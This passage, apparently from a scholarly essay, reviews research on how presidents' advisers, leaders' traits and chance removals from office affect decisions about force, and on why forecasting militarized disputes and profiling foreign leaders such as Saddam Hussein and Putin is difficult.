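Presidents seemed to want advice. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of their remarks asked for information or opinions, and 64% of the meetings included some debate. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th percentile.

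Decisions followed the same pattern. The presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries, and 702 of them were conflictual, meaning anything from threats to the use of force. Other things equal, the model predicts 0.14 conflictual decisions per meeting for the most dovish set of advisers and 0.42 for the most hawkish. Radford's extra remark, which raised the average by 0.04, would go with about 13% more conflictual decisions. The president's own score made almost no difference, as the model predicts 0.26 for the most dovish president and 0.28 for the most hawkish.

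Presidents may still matter. The sample included only eight of them, and Eisenhower's administration made 417 of the 950 decisions. Presidents also choose whom to listen to. One who already wants to strike might invite hawkish advisers to speak, and the advice would then result from the decision.

To rule this out, Jost and colleagues controlled for the topic of each meeting and compared meetings within the same administration. They also found that differences between administrations accounted for only about 4% to 18% of the variation in advisers' hawkishness, so presidents weren't simply hiring people like themselves.

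A further test left out the meetings and used the average score of the most senior advisers in each of 501 months to predict militarized disputes. A rise of 0.05 in that average was associated with about 46% more disputes (95% interval 9% to 94%). Of all the results, this one is closest to the use of force and the hardest for a president to produce by choosing whom to invite. But presidents also choose their senior advisers, and may want tougher ones when they expect trouble.

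The link between advisers' leanings and decisions held both in crises and outside them. Jost and colleagues did not measure stress, so their study can't show whether presidents rely on their advisers more when under strain.

### Two wars with Iraq

In *No Substitute for Experience*, Elizabeth Saunders (2017) argues that the effect of advisers depends on whether the president knows enough to check them. In her account, advisers examine their own plans more carefully when they expect informed questions. A president who is new to foreign policy may not notice what a briefing leaves out, so experienced advisers go largely unchecked and gather information mainly on the options they prefer. Such a president also finds it harder to tolerate a dissenter whose reputation is greater than his own.

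She compares the wars of 1991 and 2003 because many of the same officials served during both. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president. In October 1990 his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and General Colin Powell went through the plan for attacking the Iraqi army in Kuwait and judged parts of it unwise. Cheney wanted the president to understand the costs and risks before he had to choose. Bush questioned the plan closely and agreed that the forces weren't ready.

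George W. Bush had almost no background in foreign policy. On 5 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, he asked General Tommy Franks about the period after the war. Franks replied that there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns, and hardly anyone pursued the matter. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was the government's best-known sceptic about the war. Bush met him alone that January and asked, "Are you with me on this?"

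The comparison also fits poorly with Janis's argument that cohesive groups are more prone to groupthink. The inner circle of 1991 was friendly and cohesive, while the advisers of 2003 fought with each other constantly and still planned badly for the occupation.

Saunders acknowledges that the cases differ in other ways, above all because the attacks of 11 September 2001 came between them, and that she can't fully separate inexperience from hawkish preferences. The aims also differed. In 1991 George H. W. Bush wanted to drive an army out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power, so he had no occupation to plan. Her evidence from within George W. Bush's presidency avoids some of these problems. By 2007, when he sent more troops to Iraq, he was questioning his advisers much more and overruled powerful opponents of the plan. He had gained experience, but he had also watched the first plan fail,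 and either could have made him more demanding.

Jost and colleagues used their records to test a related claim, that advisers sway inexperienced presidents more. Hawkish advisers pushed decisions towards conflict about as much under experienced presidents as under novices, with no significant difference. That result counts against the idea that experience makes presidents resistant to hawks, but Saunders is mainly concerned with whether a government assesses and prepares for the risks of its actions. A count of conflictual decisions doesn't measure this, because a well-planned decision to go to war and an unplanned one count the same.

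### When advisers would calm a leader

These researchers' results give some idea of when advisers would reduce a leader's stress or anger, let it affect the decision, or add to it. But none of them made a leader stressed or angry and then watched what the advisers did.

| Situation | Likely effect of advisers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is shaken, the advisers are calm, and they have hours or days to talk | Dampen it | Case studies only, such as Israel in 1967 |
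| The same event has frightened or angered everyone | Pass it on | Kertzer and colleagues tested shared biases but not shared emotions |
| Most advisers already lean towards force | Add to it | Jost and colleagues found more conflictual decisions, without measuring emotion |
| Advisers hide their doubts from the leader | Pass it on or add to it | Case studies of groupthink, with the problem of hindsight |
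| The leader has only minutes | Pass it on | No direct comparison of leaders with and without advisers |

Advisers who lean the same way as an angry leader can add to that anger through group polarisation. Saunders explains that people who discuss a question tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards, partly because most of the arguments they hear support it. After a humiliating attack, angry people meeting to discuss it may come up with little except reasons to retaliate.

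Researchers could test whether advisers weaken or strengthen the effect of a leader's anger by having groups with a leader discuss a crisis. They would first make only the leader angry in some groups, everyone angry in others and nobody angry in the rest. For comparison, they would also make some people angry, but not others, before each decided alone. Suppose anger raised support for a military strike by 15 percentage points among those who decided alone. If it raised the share of groups choosing a strike by 5 points when only the leader was angry and by 25 when everyone was, calm advisers would be reducing the effect of anger and angry advisers would be increasing it.

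Advisers can also restrain a leader after a meeting by not carrying out orders. In September 1970 Palestinian militants hijacked several airliners and held the passengers in Jordan. Nixon ordered air strikes on Palestinian guerrillas there. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, disagreed and reported that the weather was unsuitable, and the strikes never took place. A researcher using only the record of Nixon's decisions would count the order as a decision to use force.

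## Predicting what governments will do

In September 1970 Nixon ordered air strikes in Jordan, but Laird, his defense secretary, never carried out the order. Someone who knew exactly what Nixon wanted to do would have wrongly forecast the strikes.

Historians, social scientists and forecasters all use research on leaders' psychology, but they need different things from it. A historian explaining Nixon's order can draw on everything in the archives, including what happened afterwards. A social scientist estimates an average effect, such as how much more often narcissistic presidents use force than modest ones. A forecaster has to say what one government will do next month. Average effects don't tell the forecaster this, just as knowing that young drivers crash more often than middle-aged ones doesn't tell an insurer which of them will crash tonight.

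### Would another leader have done the same?

Forecasting from a leader's psychology can work only if a different leader would have acted differently in the same position. In *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?*, Jervis (2013) asked how anyone could establish that. It is hard to test because each crisis happens only once, with one person in charge.

The Iraq war of 2003 is a good example, because a few hundred votes in Florida decided the election of 2000. Many writers have assumed that Al Gore would not have invaded Iraq. Frank Harvey argues that he very probably would have, according to the review *Ideology Realpolitik and US Foreign Policy*. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis lean the other way. They think almost any president would have invaded Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September, but that Iraq was different, according to an article from the University of Virginia's Batten School.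 Gore had voted for the 1991 war, but he criticised the plans for the next one in a speech in September 2002. He was then a private citizen without a president's briefings or responsibilities, so the speech doesn't settle the question.

The political scientist Stephen Dyson suggests that leaders matter most in ambiguous situations. Almost anyone would make the same choice when a decision is routine, or in an extreme emergency when, in a phrase Dyson takes from Jervis, the "room is on fire" and everyone runs. This qualifies Charles Hermann's expectation that personality would matter more than usual in a crisis. Personality probably matters more when the threat is serious and the right response is unclear, as in Israel in May 1967, and less after an attack like Pearl Harbor.

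Researchers can partly solve the problem by finding cases where a leader left office by chance. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, examined leaders who died in office. A heart attack has little to do with whether a country's economy is about to improve, so a sudden change in growth afterwards is evidence that the leader made a difference. They collected data on 1,108 leaders from 130 countries, of whom 65 died of natural causes and 12 in accidents, according to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, a business school's account of the work. Jones and Olken found that leaders affected growth, most strongly in autocracies.

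Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested this differently. They measured how much of the variation in economic growth was associated with who was in power, then shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served 1,000 times and measured it again. The real order accounted for 27.5% of the variation and the shuffled orders for 24.4% on average, so much of what looks like a leader's influence is luck or a trend that would have continued anyway. But only three of the 1,000 shuffles accounted for as much variation as the real order, so some of the influence is real. Shuffled terms still overlap with real ones and pick up some of their effects, so the true influence is larger than the three-point gap suggests. Berry and Fowler estimate it at about a quarter of the variation within countries. They found little evidence of it in countries that had always been democracies.

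Their method shows that leaders matter in general, but they warn that it can't estimate any individual leader's effect with confidence, which is what a forecaster needs.

### Assassins who missed

The same two economists' comparison of successful and failed assassinations provides some evidence about war. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007), a draft of that study, lists 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb would have killed him, because bad weather had stopped him flying to Berlin and he had to catch a train.

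Jones and Olken compared each country's situation a year before the assassination attempt with its situation a year after. If a small armed conflict was under way, killing the leader made it 33 percentage points more likely to intensify. If the country was in a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths, killing the leader made the war 25 points less likely to continue. Both results are uncertain, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.13 for the small conflicts and 0.08 and 0.13 for the large wars, depending on the statistical test.

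Whether an assassination attempt killed the leader made no detectable difference to whether a new war began. Jones and Olken remark that, taken literally, this suggests the First World War might have begun even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived, though he was an heir to a throne and so isn't in their data. But with so few deaths, the result is weak evidence that killing a leader has no effect. Suppose it doubled the chance of a new war from 5% to 10%. Even if all 251 countries had been at peace, comparing 59 deaths with 192 escapes would detect the doubling only about one time in five. Their figures also combine civil wars with wars between states, and a leader's temperament may affect one kind more than the other.

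Close elections provide better evidence about disputes. Bertoli and colleagues found less conflict where the older candidate had narrowly won, which implies that it mattered who took office. The effect was much larger in presidential democracies where one party controlled the government, and in well-established democracies. Leaders therefore seem to influence war and peace even in countries where they have little detectable effect on growth, perhaps because legislatures and courts constrain them less in foreign policy than at home.

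Leaders can matter a great deal and still be hard to predict. One standard objection that Byman and Pollack set out to answer is that individuals differ too much to fit any general rule.

### Ninety false alarms

Even a correct general rule may be nearly useless for warning of disputes, because disputes are rare. Suppose that leaders without a certain trait start a dispute in 5% of their years in office, and leaders with it do so in 10%. That would be a large effect by the standards of this research. If a forecaster looked at 300 years in office, 100 of them served by leaders with the trait, and gave a warning for each of those 100, on average 90 of the warnings would be false alarms and 10 of the 20 disputes would come without a warning.

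| | Leader starts a dispute | Leader starts none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (leader has the trait) | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| No warning | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The forecaster catches ten disputes, misses ten and raises 90 false alarms. That makes the forecaster right in 200 of 300 cases, or 67%, including 190 with no warning and no dispute. Someone who never gave a warning would be right in 280 cases, or 93%, but would miss all 20 disputes. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events.

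Probabilities are a better choice than warnings here, but knowing about the trait still helps little. If the forecaster said 10% for leaders who have it and 5% for those who don't, the average Brier score would be 0.0617. Someone who ignored the trait and said 6.7%, the overall rate, every time would score 0.0622. Knowing about a trait that doubles the risk therefore improves the score by less than 1%. Knowing that a leader's integrative complexity had fallen would help even less if, as Morrison's figures suggest, the chance of a crisis then rises only from 10% to 13%.

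The same trait could still be worth knowing about before an election. Over a four-year term, a yearly chance of 5% becomes a 19% chance of at least one dispute, and a yearly chance of 10% becomes 34%. A voter choosing between two otherwise similar candidates could reasonably care about that difference without knowing when a dispute would come.

Whether 90 false alarms are too many depends on how a government responds to warnings. False alarms do little harm if a warning only leads an analyst to read more of the other country's press, but if the government mobilises troops, a false alarm could start the crisis that the forecaster was trying to predict. Officials as overconfident as those in Friedman's surveys may also act on a one-in-ten chance as if the crisis were probable.

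### Testing a forecast on disputes it hasn't seen

A model with enough variables can fit almost any set of past events, which is one reason to doubt Harden's models of presidential wars. To find out whether a model's patterns hold more generally, researchers have to test it on cases they didn't use to build it (an out-of-sample test). Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, urged political scientists to do this routinely. They pointed out that most empirical research on politics relies on associations within one set of data, and they used conflict between states as their worked example.

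Researchers who study leaders have almost never predicted what governments will do. There seems to be no published test that uses leaders' traits, or scores from their speeches, to forecast disputes left out of the data used to build the model. Carter and Smith found a link between leaders' backgrounds and disputes, and Morrison found one between simpler language and coming crises, but each link describes the past cases used to estimate it.

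Such a test would be fairly easy to run with the LEAD dataset on leaders' lives. Researchers could build two models from data up to 1980, one using only the usual facts about states (military power, alliances, past disputes) and one that also used facts about their leaders. They would then use both to forecast the disputes of 1981 to 2004. If the second model's forecasts were no better, knowing leaders' backgrounds would not help forecasters, even if the effects of those backgrounds had looked significant.

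A test of prediction would have to use only information that existed at the time. A forecaster in 1963 could have looked up Lyndon Johnson's war service and scored his speeches, but historians didn't rate his narcissism until decades later.

The closest existing test concerns a different outcome. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) forecast when leaders would lose power by irregular means, such as a coup, and one of its models relied on the leaders' characteristics. On months kept back for testing, that model ranked a month with an irregular change above a month without one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but fewer than 5% of its warnings were right. The published percentages are consistent with a model that gave 64 warnings and caught three of the eight changes that occurred. Its accuracy was 98.3%, while a model that never gave a warning would have scored about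 99.8%. Combining it with the other models raised the share of correct warnings only to about 7%. Losing office in a coup is also not the leader's own decision, so even a good forecast of it would be little help in predicting whether that leader would escalate a dispute.

### How well other models do

Leaders' traits would be added to models that don't predict conflict very well. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes*, from 2007, noted that no statistical model had put the chance of an international conflict above 50%. Those low estimates may be right, because the probability of a rare event is seldom that high. But a government that acted only when a model put the chance of conflict above 50% would never have acted.

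Methods have improved since then, though less for disputes between states than for other kinds of conflict. In *Catching the trigger?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Herlé (2023) tried to forecast militarized disputes between pairs of states month by month from 1995 to 2014. The models used 11 slow-changing facts about each pair and 268 monthly counts of events in the news, such as threats and meetings. Herlé tested them on cases not used in training.

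The models were good at predicting whether a dispute would be going on in a given month and how far it would escalate. They were poor at predicting when a new one would begin, and Herlé judged them unfit in that form for any early-warning system. Much of their success may come from the persistence of disputes, since one that is under way in March will often still be under way in April. The news counts, which should have picked up rising tension, didn't improve the forecasts.

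Even these results make the models look more accurate than they would be in practice, as Herlé acknowledges, because half the test cases were conflicts. Suppose a model catches 80% of new disputes and wrongly gives a warning in 10% of quiet months. In a test with 100 new disputes and 100 quiet months, 80 of its 90 warnings are right. But if new disputes actually begin in one month in 1,000, then 100,000 months contain 100 of them. The model still catches 80, but it also raises 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in 100 is right.

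Information about a leader's psychology might help these models predict when disputes will begin, which they do badly. Power and alliances change too slowly to explain why a dispute began in June and not in March, but a new leader can take office, or a leader's way of talking can change, within months. That makes the idea worth testing, though it may not improve the predictions, since monthly news counts had the same advantage and didn't help.

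### The other side's leader

Escalation depends on both sides, so a forecaster who understood one leader perfectly would still need to know how the opponent would respond. In the dispute over 100 square kilometres, suppose that a cautious leader would issue an ultimatum 10% of the time and a bold one 20% of the time. Some opponents would resist an ultimatum 10% of the time and others 90%. If fighting begins whenever the opponent resists, the chance of fighting against the less resistant opponent is 1% with a cautious leader and 2% with a bold one. Against the more resistant opponent, it is 9% and 18%.

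| | Opponent who usually yields | Opponent who usually resists |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader | 1% | 9% |
| Bold leader | 2% | 18% |

The cautious leader with a stubborn opponent is in more danger than the bold leader with a yielding one. A researcher who looked only at the leaders issuing ultimatums would correctly find that boldness doubles the risk, but would miss the opponent's larger influence.

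Real opponents also adapt to what they expect from each other. A bold leader who knows the other side will resist may never send an ultimatum. A government that thinks its neighbour's leader is reckless may give way before any threat, and then the archives record no dispute. The most feared leaders could therefore look fairly peaceful in the data.

Some researchers now study leaders in pairs. *Interactive leader psychology and the ebb and flow of interstate rivalry* (Foster and Keller, 2023) examines how the psychology of both leaders relates to the course of long-running rivalries. *Leader similarity and international conflict* (DiLorenzo and Rooney, 2025) measures how alike two leaders were, using 58 facts about leaders' lives from the LEAD dataset. Between 1946 and 2004, pairs with more similar backgrounds had significantly fewer militarized disputes, including fewer deadly ones and fewer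 wars. DiLorenzo and Rooney think similar people trust each other more easily and so find each other's promises and warnings more believable.

Most of these facts date from before the leaders took office, so the disputes can't have caused them. But similar countries tend to produce similar leaders. Two rich democracies may both be run by lawyers who never served in the army, and rich democracies rarely fight each other whoever runs them. DiLorenzo and Rooney adjusted for many differences between pairs of states and still found the link. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

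Their result is also in tension with Horowitz and Stam's finding that former rebels start more disputes. When two former rebels face each other, their similarity predicts peace but their pasts predict conflict. In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam while veteran communist revolutionaries led both countries. One war can't disprove an average tendency, but a forecaster who relied on similarity would have been badly wrong.

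A deeper limit on prediction comes from the bargaining theory that DiLorenzo and Rooney build on. Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two governments that agreed about how a war would go could usually find a settlement that both preferred. They fail to find one partly because each has reason to hide some of what it knows about its own strength and resolve. In 1999 the political scientist Erik Gartzke concluded that war may be unpredictable for this reason. If public facts made it clear that a war was coming and who would give way, both governments could see them too and would have an incentive to settle. Psychology weakens this argument a little, because an angry or overconfident leader may ignore what everyone else can see.

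### Profiles for presidents

Governments have long used psychological assessments of foreign leaders without relying on statistical models. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post founded the CIA's Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior. Before the Camp David talks of 1978, its team wrote studies of the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin. President Carter recalled in his memoirs that he had read them closely. The two leaders reached an agreement after thirteen days.

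In *Bringing the Leader Back In*, a 2025 commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI, Consuelo Thiers argues for reviving leadership analysis. Thiers writes that the CIA cut this work back after the Cold War, and that Jerrold Post thought the cuts contributed to later intelligence surprises. Thiers says it is unclear how much governments use leadership analysis now, how much influence it has, or whether it draws on evidence.

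Her main example is Vladimir Putin. Profiles based on his statements show that he sounded fairly cooperative early in his presidency, more frustrated by the time of the 2008 war in Georgia, and much more hostile to the United States, NATO and the European Union after he annexed Crimea in 2014. She argues that Western governments adjusted to this too slowly. She may well be right, and such a trend is useful for deciding how far to trust him. But it ran for well over a decade before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so an analyst who had treated it as a sign of imminent invasion would have raised a false alarm in most of those years.

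Little public evidence exists about how accurate profiles are. The best-known success is the psychoanalyst Walter Langer's 1943 study of Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor. Langer listed eight ways Hitler's career might end and called suicide the most plausible. Hitler killed himself in April 1945. The prediction was impressive, but people remember it because it came true, and nobody knows how many forgotten profiles were wrong.

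Other profiles are hard to score as right or wrong. In December 1990 Jerrold Post told Congress that Iraqi president Saddam Hussein was not mad but a calculating man who often miscalculated, in part because his advisers were afraid to contradict him. He added that Saddam had reversed himself before when a policy threatened his survival. Saddam still had troops in Kuwait when the bombing began. The profile fit that outcome, but it would also have fit a withdrawal.

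Profiles can also be useful without forecasting anything. Carter needed to know how to talk to Begin, not how likely Begin was to sign. Carter recalled that the profiles helped, but this is weak evidence because nobody knows how the talks would have gone without them, and he could also offer both sides American aid and diplomatic support.

An intelligence service could easily measure the value of profiles. It would give analysts a few hundred questions about what foreign leaders would do in the coming months, let a randomly chosen half read the profiles, and compare the two groups' Brier scores. Mandel and Barnes showed with Canadian forecasts that secret judgements can be scored. No government appears to have published such a test of profiles.

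### Diagnosis at a distance

Profiling becomes riskier when it turns into medical diagnosis. *Inside the minds of power* (2025), an article in *The Strategist*, which is published by an Australian security institute, argues that a clinical diagnosis requires direct contact with the patient and that any judgement from afar involves speculation. Commentators call Trump a narcissist or Putin paranoid without any diagnostic basis. The article still favours systematic profiling, arguing that officials already judge leaders informally, by intuition and under pressure, and would do better with expert help.

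In 1964 *Fact* magazine asked thousands of American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. More than a thousand replied that he wasn't, though hardly any could have examined him. Goldwater sued the magazine and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association told its members that it was unethical to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they had examined that person and had permission to speak. Jerrold Post's work for the government didn't fit easily with that rule, and he argued that experts sometimes had a duty to inform the public about dangerous leaders.

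Wrongly diagnosing an enemy leader in a crisis could do more harm than a diagnosis that insults a candidate. A government that believes the leader is insane may conclude that threats can't deter him and that it should strike first. If it believes he is paranoid, it may dismiss his complaints about troops on his border even when the troops are there. Almost anything he does later can then seem to confirm the diagnosis, since a delusional man might either attack or wait.

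Analysts can avoid much of this by describing what a leader has done instead of what is supposedly wrong with him. For example, a colleague can check the claim that "he backed down in three of his four past confrontations, each time after the other side offered him a way to save face." The claim also suggests trying such an offer again.
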